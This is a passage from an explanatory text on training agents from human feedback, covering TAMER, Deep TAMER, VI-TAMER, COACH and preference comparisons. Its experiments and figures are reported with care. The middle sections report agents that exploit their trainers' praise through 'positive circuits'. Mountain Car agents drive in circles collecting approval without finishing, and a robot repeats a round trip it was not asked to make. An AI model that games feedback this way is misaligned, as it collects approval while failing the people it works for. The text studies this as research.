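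In this example, the trainer's disapproval made the robot try something new. Knox and Stone found that this led to enough exploration for their tasks, but they note that the agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate.

Features let one press change the agent's predictions for many situations. In Tetris, blocks of different shapes fall one at a time, and the player places them to complete rows, which then disappear. The features describe how a placement changes the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes beneath the blocks. If the trainer disapproves of a placement that leaves a hole, the agent predicts less approval for other placements that would leave one.

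The agent has to learn ratings of actions, not just of states. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) modelled approval as a function of the state alone, and their agent made no appreciable progress. They suggest that the trainer's presses would have had to rank all the states correctly, which is hard even in a small task. With ratings of actions, the trainer only has to get the best action rated highest in each state. T-REX can score states alone because its agent then practises with reinforcement learning.

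### Crediting a delayed signal

People take time to react. A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so it is usually clear which placement the trainer's press refers to. But in Mountain Car, another of Knox and Stone's test tasks, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer responds.

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has a single recent action in mind, and they give each action credit equal to the probability that it was the one. Let p(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives credit

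$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The action before it covers delays from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, and 0.1 seconds of that falls within the window, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5% each. The agent mixes the features of these actions in the same proportions and updates its weights as though the mixture were a single action.

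Knox and colleagues took the typical shape of the delay in trainers' responses from a 1984 psychology experiment that measured how quickly people responded in visual searches. They also expected trainers to respond to what an agent seems about to do, as a dog owner shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. In an earlier experiment with a simulated kitchen, 15 of 18 people rewarded an agent for empty bowls or trays it had not yet touched. TAMER attributes feedback only to past actions, so it assigns these signals to the wrong actions.

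### Why the agent doesn't plan

Reinforcement learning programs face a much longer delay. A checkers program may receive no reward until the end of the game, and then has to work out which of its moves contributed to the result. A TAMER agent leaves that judgment to the trainer. Knox and colleagues give the example of a trainer who disapproves of a checkers move because it will lead to trouble later, even though it loses no pieces immediately.

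If the trainer has weighed the long-term effects correctly, the action with the highest predicted approval is also the best action in the long run, so the agent can choose well even if it is myopic and considers only immediate approval. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) compares TAMER to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values. The main difference is that a Q-learning agent has to estimate future consequences itself, while a TAMER agent relies on a person who has already considered them.

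This turns a hard reinforcement learning problem into ordinary prediction, in which each press labels an example. But the trainer may label the same action differently over time. Knox and colleagues compare the trainer to someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, who at first rewards the dog for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. The trainer may therefore press "good" because the agent has improved, rather than because the action meets a fixed standard. TAMER updates its weights a little after each press, so recent feedback can gradually override older feedback. COACH, a later method, instead treats feedback as a judgement of how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour.

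In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for such changes in the ratings that 50 people gave to agents playing three games. In two of the games, the same person often rated similar-looking clips very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, though lapses of attention could also produce it.

Because the agent depends on the trainer for foresight, Knox and Stone expected its performance to be "limited by the information provided by the teacher". This limit is a form of the judgement ceiling, so the agent may still play better than its trainer.

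### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science, trained Tetris agents. They knew nothing about the features or the learning algorithm. Each person practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. The agents never received the score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, classes TAMER as reward replacement because predicted approval takes the place of the task's own reward.

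By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had taught themselves:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
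| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines per game. The figures for early games probably exaggerate TAMER's lead over policy iteration. Knox and Stone say elsewhere in the 2009 paper that policy iteration began with hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game.

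Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method, rather than the trainers' judgement, was limiting the agent. Like TAMER, some far more successful Tetris programs used weighted sums of similar features, so a weighted sum can represent much better play. In their 2008 paper, they suggested that the problem might be TAMER's incremental updates with a constant step size, or that a weighted sum might be adequate for choosing good moves but not for predicting a person's ratings. They didn't test either explanation, so we can't tell from the Tetris scores how good an agent these trainers could have produced with a better learning method.

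Knox and Stone compared the agents only with other programs, so the results don't show whether the agents surpassed their trainers. A comparison with people would have needed care, because the agent only chose where each piece would land, while a human player has to steer it there as it falls.

Mountain Car is a simpler task in which a car must drive back and forth between two slopes to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. It tests the trainer's foresight because driving away from the goal is sometimes correct. If the trainer approved only of movement towards the goal, the car would learn to drive only that way and get stuck.

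Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice. They compared the others with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the 3-episode version throughout. They were also faster than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, and about equal to it after that. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

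Knox and Stone concluded from the two tasks that TAMER produces a good policy quickly, but that a well-tuned program learning by itself tends to end up with a better one after many more attempts.

### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

TAMER's original weighted sum works only if a designer can supply useful features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a neural network that learns from screen images. They tested this version on Atari Bowling, in which the player positions a character, rolls a ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

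Two consecutive screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to use from a few minutes of feedback. Before any trainer gave feedback, the researchers trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct the originals. The trainer's feedback then only had to teach a small network to predict, from these 100 numbers, a rating for each of the four possible actions: move up, move down, bowl or do nothing.

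The agent also used each signal more than once. It stored every press together with the actions that the press might refer to, and returned to this collection every 10 time steps. People pressed a key only about once every 25 steps, so most of the learning took place between presses. For each press h and possible action a, the network reduced the loss

$$w\,[\hat{H}(s,a) - h]^2$$

Here w is the probability that the trainer had that action in mind. TAMER compared the press with a weighted mixture of actions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each action separately. Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each press counted as a rating of about 76 steps.

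Nine people each played two full games, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes. By the end, it had also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, and the other three produced one that roughly matched them.

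The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the screen images in the same time. Two reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score also failed in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues report that such algorithms still play Bowling badly after 50 to 100 million steps. Deep TAMER also beat the best earlier method, which learned from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues suggest that approval has an advantage over demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise.

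### How the Bowling agents beat their trainers

According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the experiment confirms that an agent's performance is "not capped by the trainers' expertise". This is right if expertise means skill at playing the game. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent overcame the limit Knox and Stone expected, because that limit concerns what the trainer can tell the agent.

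The measure of the trainers' own skill was also rough, because it came from two games each, played partly to familiarise them with Bowling. Some would probably have scored higher with practice. The agents' scores also fluctuated during training, so any single comparison between an agent and its trainer is unreliable. The averages are stronger evidence, and the professional tester's score makes it less likely that the agents won only because their trainers were beginners.

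Bowling also suits a machine because each frame starts with the same arrangement of pins, so an agent that has found one good throw can presumably repeat it. A person who knows the same throw must still get the position and timing right every time. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from throwing more consistently.

The timing of the feedback suggests another explanation. The agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues also tried Knox and Stone's delay distribution, which gives more weight to fast reactions. The researchers think this was because trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell. The feedback typically came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or curve it judged. Knox and Stone's distribution gives only about 1% of the credit to actions in that range, while a distribution that treats all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely gives them 53%.

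A trainer who waits to see how many pins fall doesn't need to know in advance which throws are good. The agent can try a throw the trainer would never have thought of, and if it knocks down nine pins, the trainer can press the key for good and the agent can learn to repeat it. This would allow an agent to outperform its trainer quite easily, because the trainer only has to recognise a good result. In the checkers example, by contrast, the trainer has to foresee trouble.

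Bowling allows this because the result of a throw appears within the four seconds for which the agent assigns credit. If the parcel robot takes several minutes to reach the door, it won't credit a press on its arrival to the turn it made at the junction, so the trainer would have to judge the turn when the robot makes it. Warnell and colleagues tested only bowling, so their experiment doesn't show whether agents would also surpass trainers who had to judge actions before seeing their results.

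### Larger groups and real robots

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) tested Deep TAMER with 50 people on a modified version of Bowling and two maze games, one in which the agent searched for treasure and one in which it chased an opponent. The agents had to choose positions and distances from a continuous range, so the researchers added a second network that learned to pick the action with the highest predicted rating. Each person trained an agent for 5 minutes on Bowling and 10 minutes on each maze game.

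Bowling agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests beat reinforcement learning programs by about 10 points after the same training time. In the treasure hunt, the agents learned faster than the programs, but in the chase they were no better. The pattern was similar for all 50 people. We would expect these results if approval works best when results appear quickly, since the benefit of a turn in a maze may appear only several moves later. But the chase was also harder in other ways, including an opponent that ran away, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

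In the cognitive tests, people who were better at predicting a moving ball's position or rotating shapes in their minds tended to train better agents for the treasure hunt, and people with faster reactions tended to train better agents for the chase. Quick reactions may help because the agent then credits the right actions. These are correlations, but they fit Knox and Stone's expectation that an agent's performance depends on the information its trainer provides.

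*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same games and also recruited 50 people. Trainers moved a mouse to give continuous ratings, and the agent planned ahead using these ratings and the game's own reward for success. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's, while on Bowling the methods performed similarly. Because GUIDE changed several things at once, the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

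Ji and Chen later turned the GUIDE ratings into comparisons. They assumed that a person's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds, which gives ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. They fitted a reward to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then pooled the rewards learned from different people. In the harder games, agents trained on the pooled reward did better than agents trained on an expert-designed reward. This change moves the method from the approval route to the reward route, because the agent no longer acts directly on the ratings.

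Trainers need some understanding of the task even if they don't need to be good at it. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 561 people signed up to train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers discarded the data of 63, including three who had never played the game and couldn't judge what Mario was doing.

Trainers may also be too generous. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a real robot arm moving a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, yet people pressed the "good" key 1.7 times as often as the "bad" key. When the robot had a cuter face on its screen, the ratio was 2.65, though with so few people the difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Some participants encouraged the robot or said it was trying its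 best. Extra praise doesn't harm a TAMER agent if better actions still get more of it, but if the trainer praises the first mediocre action the agent tries, the agent has no reason to try another.

TAMER has also worked on a physical robot, which learned with a person's feedback as its only form of evaluation in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. More recent studies have replaced the key press with brain signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) compares robot agents trained on these signals with agents trained on hand-written rewards. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses recordings from 21 people who watched or steered a robot as it fetched and placed objects. It measures the trained agents by their return and success rate.

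None of these comparisons shows whether a robot became better at its task than the person who trained it. The clearest direct evidence comes from the nine people who trained agents to bowl. Karalus and Lindner warn that random variation can easily mislead researchers who test such methods with only a few people. They avoided this problem by using a program as the trainer, basing its feedback on a policy that already solved the task. Simulated trainers make experiments easy to repeat, but a trainer that approves only of what it would have done itself can't teach an agent to outperform it.

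## Looking ahead: the same feedback read as reward or as approval

A TAMER agent acts directly on its predictions of the trainer's ratings. The same predictions could also serve as a reward, and the agent would then look for behaviour that collects the most approval over time. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone built an agent called VI-TAMER that can do either. It learns the trainer's ratings as TAMER does and then chooses the action a that maximises

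$$\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and V(s′) is the maximum discounted approval the agent expects to collect from there on. With γ = 0 the second term disappears, which leaves an ordinary TAMER agent. With γ near 1, the agent may take an action the trainer dislikes in order to reach a state where it expects a lot of approval. The agent calculates V by value iteration (the "VI" in its name), which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its neighbours. This requires a model of where each action leads.

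### What planning can gain

Suppose the parcel robot can make three deliveries an hour by the main road or five by a lane. The trainer wrongly believes that the lane is blocked and presses the key for bad whenever the robot turns into it. A robot with γ = 0 predicts disapproval for that turn, so it keeps to the main road. A robot that has learned only that deliveries are good, and whose map shows the lane, will try the lane and make five deliveries an hour.

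Even with a high discount factor, this gain depends on what the feedback contained. Suppose the robot has learned both ratings, +1 for a delivery and −1 for turning into the lane, and adds them up. Each trip through the lane then earns 0, so the main road is better. If a delivery earns +5, the lane earns 5 × (5 − 1) = 20 an hour and the main road 3 × 5 = 15, so the robot takes the lane. Ignoring discounting, a delivery must be worth more than 2.5 times the size of the disapproval for planning to override the trainer's mistake.

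Despite the possible gains, researchers who trained agents with human feedback had mostly avoided high discount factors (γ). Knox and Stone note that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, while earlier projects with human trainers had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One had used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so praise one second in the future counted for only about 13% of its value. None of these researchers had remarked on the pattern, which Knox and Stone suspected came from the way people praise.

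### Positive circuits

Suppose the goal is five steps away, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.3 for each step back. The attempt ends at the goal, and the feedback ends with it. An agent with γ = 0 walks straight there, because a step forward always has the higher rating. An agent that looks ahead compares totals:

| Behaviour | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
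| Walk to the goal in five steps | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Step forward and back for ever at the start | 1.5 | 3.8 | 35.3 |
| Walk four steps, then step back and forward for ever | 2.7 | 5.5 | 37.2 |

At γ = 0.99, stepping forward and back forever at the start is worth (1 − 0.3 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 35, about seven times as much as reaching the goal. The best plan is to walk up to the goal and step back and forth in front of it, which beats finishing at any γ above about 0.75. The trainer could prevent this by punishing each step back as strongly as they praise a step forward, or by making the last step worth about 35 ordinary ones. But each press was a reasonable comment on the step it followed, so the trainer has little reason to check their total.

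Knox and Stone call a repeatable sequence that earns more praise than punishment a *positive circuit*. Such circuits are more likely when people praise freely, as they tend to do. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

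In the first of six experiments, Knox and Stone took the ratings that 19 of these people had given while teaching agents in Mountain Car and used them as a fixed reward. For each set of ratings, they trained new agents at 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, for 4,000 attempts each. At γ = 1, all 19 sets led to the worst possible result: the car never reached the top of the hill within the 400-step limit. The same happened with 18 of the sets at γ = 0.99. Yet with every set, agents received more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they had learned to collect approval without doing the task. All five of the γ = 1 agents that Knox and Stone watched drove in circles.

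Those trainers had given their feedback to myopic agents, and they might have behaved differently with an agent that looked ahead. The second experiment therefore let people train VI-TAMER live, in a maze of 30 cells where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. The 42 people left after exclusions trained agents with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006).

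The trainers adapted to the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 all of them gave more praise than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers gave ratings that contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they praised. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did.

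Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found the same habit in people training a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The 39 participants rated each possible move on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to delicious treats (+1). The researchers added up the ratings for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, and the average was 1.20.

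These people did not think of dogs as myopic. When asked, 92% said a dog would accept two scoldings to get four rounds of praise afterwards. They created circuits anyway, which suggests that they were using praise to tell the dog a move was correct, not as a reward it would try to collect. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, confirmed the bias in three larger sets of experiments, in one of which people trained agents that did treat the feedback as reward.

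If praise is a comment on an action, an agent interprets it correctly with γ = 0 but not with a high γ. However, people sometimes praise actions that aren't the best ones. In the 2015 study, 17 of the 39 participants praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Given such praise, an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to turn round, and one with a high γ could walk up and down the path forever to keep earning praise.

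### Tasks that never end

An agent in a positive circuit avoids the goal because reaching it stops the praise. Knox and Stone removed that penalty by making the task continuous, so an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and could keep collecting praise. In the five-step example, an agent that keeps walking forward now earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, far more than any circuit earns.

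The third experiment repeated the maze with this change, and 107 people trained the agents. Agents with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time live human feedback consistently trained an agent that looks far ahead.

The researchers then tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route. When started from each of ten cells off the best route, 18 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal within 100 steps every time. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Some agents may have visited those cells more often in training, which would have helped them. In a harder test, the researchers blocked the route two cells before the goal and gave the agents no further feedback. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents found another route. Only one of 12 did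 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values.

Nine agents therefore found a route that their trainers had not taught, as the robot did with the lane. They had learned that the area around the goal was worth reaching, and the planner found a way there. But ten agents with the same discount factor failed, presumably because their trainers' presses had been more about the old route than the goal.

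The test also doesn't show an agent outperforming its trainer. The detour was no better than the original route, and a person could presumably have found it too in a maze of 30 cells. In their first report of this work, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) wrote that this kind of planning leads an agent to policies better than those the trainer knows. In the longer article, they wrote only that it has the potential to do so, which fits the evidence better.

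### When the agent cannot plan everywhere

VI-TAMER updated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times between moves. That would be impossible in a task with millions of states, where a planner has to concentrate on the states near the agent. For the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone built such a planner, which simulated sequences of 40 moves from the agent's current position. In the continuous maze with γ = 0.99, the agent using this planner took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER.

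Praise again seems to have caused the trouble. The agent starts with a value of zero for every cell, and general praise raises the value of the cells it has visited above that of the others. The agent therefore stays near familiar cells and never gets the feedback that would show it where the goal is. High initial values would make it explore, but Knox and Stone worry that it would then ignore the trainer for so long that people would give up.

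The fifth experiment reused the 19 fixed sets of ratings from Mountain Car and the same learning algorithm, which also concentrates on nearby states. Making the task continuous helped at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 up, and at 0.99 it shortened attempts by 153 steps. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7. Agents with γ = 0.7 reached the goal 8 steps sooner than myopic ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

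In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. The continuous version of VI-TAMER again did best. When reaching the goal or the pit ended the attempt, the planner that searched only nearby states was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suggest that this weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits. A more capable planner can thus produce worse behaviour if it maximises the wrong reading of the feedback.

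Knox and Stone concluded that, for practical purposes, agents should treat human feedback myopically, but that researchers should keep working on agents that look ahead because the possible gains are larger. Their advice applies to feedback that people give freely, move by move. A trainer who pressed a key only at each delivery would create no circuits, but the agent would have to reach the first delivery without help.

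### Praise for doing better than before

VI-TAMER and TAMER both assume that an action deserves the same rating whenever the agent takes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people don't rate that way. In its experiment, people trained a virtual dog that had previously behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the final round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step +9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

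MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action over the agent's current behaviour. A version of their paper illustrates this with three possible actions, and the parcel robot can serve as a similar example. From the junction, the courtyard has an action value of 3, the street 2, and a long, five-move detour 1. If the robot always takes the detour, turning into the street has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned to take the courtyard, the same turn has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. Praise for taking the courtyard fades to zero as the robot comes to choose it every time.

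Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the agent's policy directly. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\, f$$

where f is the feedback, π(s,a) is the probability with which the agent chooses the action and α is a step size. The fraction gives the direction in which the action becomes more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, these steps increase the agent's expected return until no small change to the policy would improve it further. The agent needs no map and does no planning, because the trainer's sense of what counts as an improvement already takes the future into account.

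MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, which looks ahead, in a small grid where the agent had to go round some forbidden cells. A program played the trainer and gave three kinds of feedback, with 99 runs of each combination:

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | TAMER, γ = 0 | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for forbidden cells | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first, reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
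| The same, plus praise for each correct action | Failed because of positive circuits | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage over current behaviour | Slow, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the table doesn't show which is best for human trainers. That depends on which row best describes how people give feedback, and the dog study is evidence for the last row.

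On a real wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and tended to forget, because it adjusts its predicted rating towards the latest rating. After many rapid presses had taught the robot to stay still near the ball, a single press of praise for staying lowered the predicted rating, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers trained the robot, so the result is better evidence of what an expert can do with COACH than of what the general public can.

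COACH also lets the trainer reward results. It keeps a fading record of past actions, and the key the trainer presses sets how quickly the record fades. With ordinary praise, an action from one second earlier gets about a fifth as much credit as the latest one, while with the strongest praise, even an action from a minute earlier gets more than 80% as much. A trainer who is surprised to see a parcel arrive early could therefore reinforce the earlier turn into the lane, which TAMER's credit window of a few seconds would not allow. But the robot would first have to take that turn often enough despite the trainer's disapproval.

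*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH and kept its premise that a trainer's feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues examined what happens if that premise is false. They point out that COACH leaves out the discount factor and so behaves as if γ were 1. Suppose one route earns 4 and then 10, and another earns 10 at once. The first is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH favors it at any γ. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t, and they prove that it converges whether the trainer gives rewards, marks actions as correct or incorrect, or gives advantages.

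For trainers who mark correct actions with 1 and others with 0, the proof sums the marks over an infinite sequence of steps. In a task that ends at the goal, an agent could collect more marks by stepping back and forth than by finishing, which is how Q-learning failed in the table. Shah and colleagues accept that the original COACH should converge when the feedback is the advantage, and they cite Ho and colleagues' evidence that people seldom give simple one-step rewards. Their criticism therefore matters most for trainers who behave differently from those in the dog studies.

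### Comparisons that already contain the best choice

Advantage also appears, unintentionally, in methods that learn from comparisons. A clip's regret is the negative sum of its actions' advantages under the best possible policy, and it predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. Most reward learners nevertheless assume that people choose by summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret, the scores such a learner assigns to each step estimate the advantage. The learner then treats these scores as rewards and plans to maximize their sum.

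If the estimates are exact, the mistake does no harm beyond wasting computation on planning ahead. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the best total an agent can expect from any state is also 0. V(s′) in the formula at the start of this section is therefore 0 everywhere, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate score whatever the value of γ.

Small errors can do more damage. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, so training may leave them all too high or too low. In the parcel example, driving one step back out of the courtyard has an advantage of −2 and returning has an advantage of 0. If every score is 1.5 too high, those moves score −0.5 and 1.5, so the robot gains 1 on each round trip and keeps repeating it instead of delivering the parcel. If the scores are so low that every move scores below zero, the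 agent tries to end the attempt as soon as it can, even in a task that it should keep doing. A myopic agent avoids both problems, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which move scores highest.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using a program that compared clips by regret. Treating the scores as a reward gave different performance from acting on them directly in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which method did better. Letting some clips run past the end of the attempt, with a score of 0 for each extra step, brought the scores closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

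When Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on the estimated advantages, the agents learned faster than others trained on the true reward, because the advantages already indicated which move was best. This may help explain why learners that assume summed reward have worked so well with human comparisons. Some of their apparent skill at planning for a learned reward may come from the raters' knowledge of the right moves.

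Chatbot training fits the same account. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models learned a "reward" from comparisons between answers, then trained the model to maximise the score of each answer separately. In a conversation of many turns, this amounts to setting γ = 0, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward but correct if it is an advantage. The developers could run the same code under either interpretation, but if the score is an advantage, the model is trained to give answers the rater approves of, and the rater has to consider where the conversation is heading.

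Whether a machine learns a reward or approval therefore depends on whether people judged results or decisions, not on the type of feedback. The blocked lane shows why this affects the machine's chance of surpassing them. Suppose the trainer believes the lane is blocked, and so prefers a short clip of the robot continuing along the main road to one of it turning into the lane. Knox and colleagues' analysis uses the true regret, but a person can only judge by what they believe the regret to be. The learned "reward" then penalises the turn, and a robot that plans with it keeps to the main road at any discount factor.

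If the trainer instead compares two whole hours of work, they rank the hour in the lane first because it has five parcels to the other's three, whatever they believed about the lane. T-REX also trains on short clips, but each clip gets its label from a ranking of whole attempts, so a clip of the robot entering the lane would count in favour of entering it.

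## Tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate

The trainer who thought the lane was blocked could still have driven the parcel robot along the main road. For some tasks, a person cannot give even a poor demonstration through the machine's body, so an imitator has nothing to copy. The person may still be useful as a judge if they can pick the better of two attempts by the machine more often than chance.

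A person may be unable to demonstrate a task because they lack the skill, as with the simulated helicopters that Knox and Stone mention, or because the controls make it too difficult. Knox and Stone also mention a robot with too many joints for a simple control panel. Even an excellent dancer could not make such a robot dance by working dozens of motors at once. They expected feedback to work in both situations, but their experiments used Tetris and Mountain Car, which people can play. Christiano and colleagues tried the idea on simulated bodies that are hard for anyone to steer, using comparisons instead of approval.

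### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method runs three processes at once. The agent practises with reinforcement learning to maximise the current estimate of the reward. A program cuts pairs of short clips from this practice and shows each pair to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or says the two can't be compared. A third process fits the reward estimate to the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The new estimate changes how the agent practises, which produces new clips to ask about.

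To make its questions informative, the program trains three reward networks on different samples of the answers, considers ten times as many pairs as it needs, and shows the person those on which the networks' predictions differ most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. For the robots, a quarter of the questions concern an agent that moves at random. The rate of questions then falls to half its starting level after two million steps.

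The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. After a person had chosen between two clips 900 times, which took less than an hour of their time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. It had practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Each choice carries at most one bit, so the person conveyed at most 900 bits, about the size of a 110-character sentence in a text file.

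HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from another 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars. It did so much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. Enduro's score rewards overtaking, so training on it would have produced different behavior. In all three cases, the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

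OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, among other things. The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found the result much less elegant. A person comparing clips can react to what the robot did, without having to anticipate what it might do as the writer of a formula must. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar difference in language models, which are worse at listing every acceptable answer in advance than at judging a given answer.

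### Comparisons in place of the true score

Nobody has a true reward for a backflip, so Christiano and colleagues also used standard tasks whose true reward they could hide from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that read the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which guides the agent earlier.

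Depending on the task, a human comparison was anywhere from half as useful as one of the program's to equally useful. On Ant, people did significantly better than the program. They had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a more useful hint than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on the program's comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true score in Beam Rider and Pong, approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. In most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 from the program, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program.

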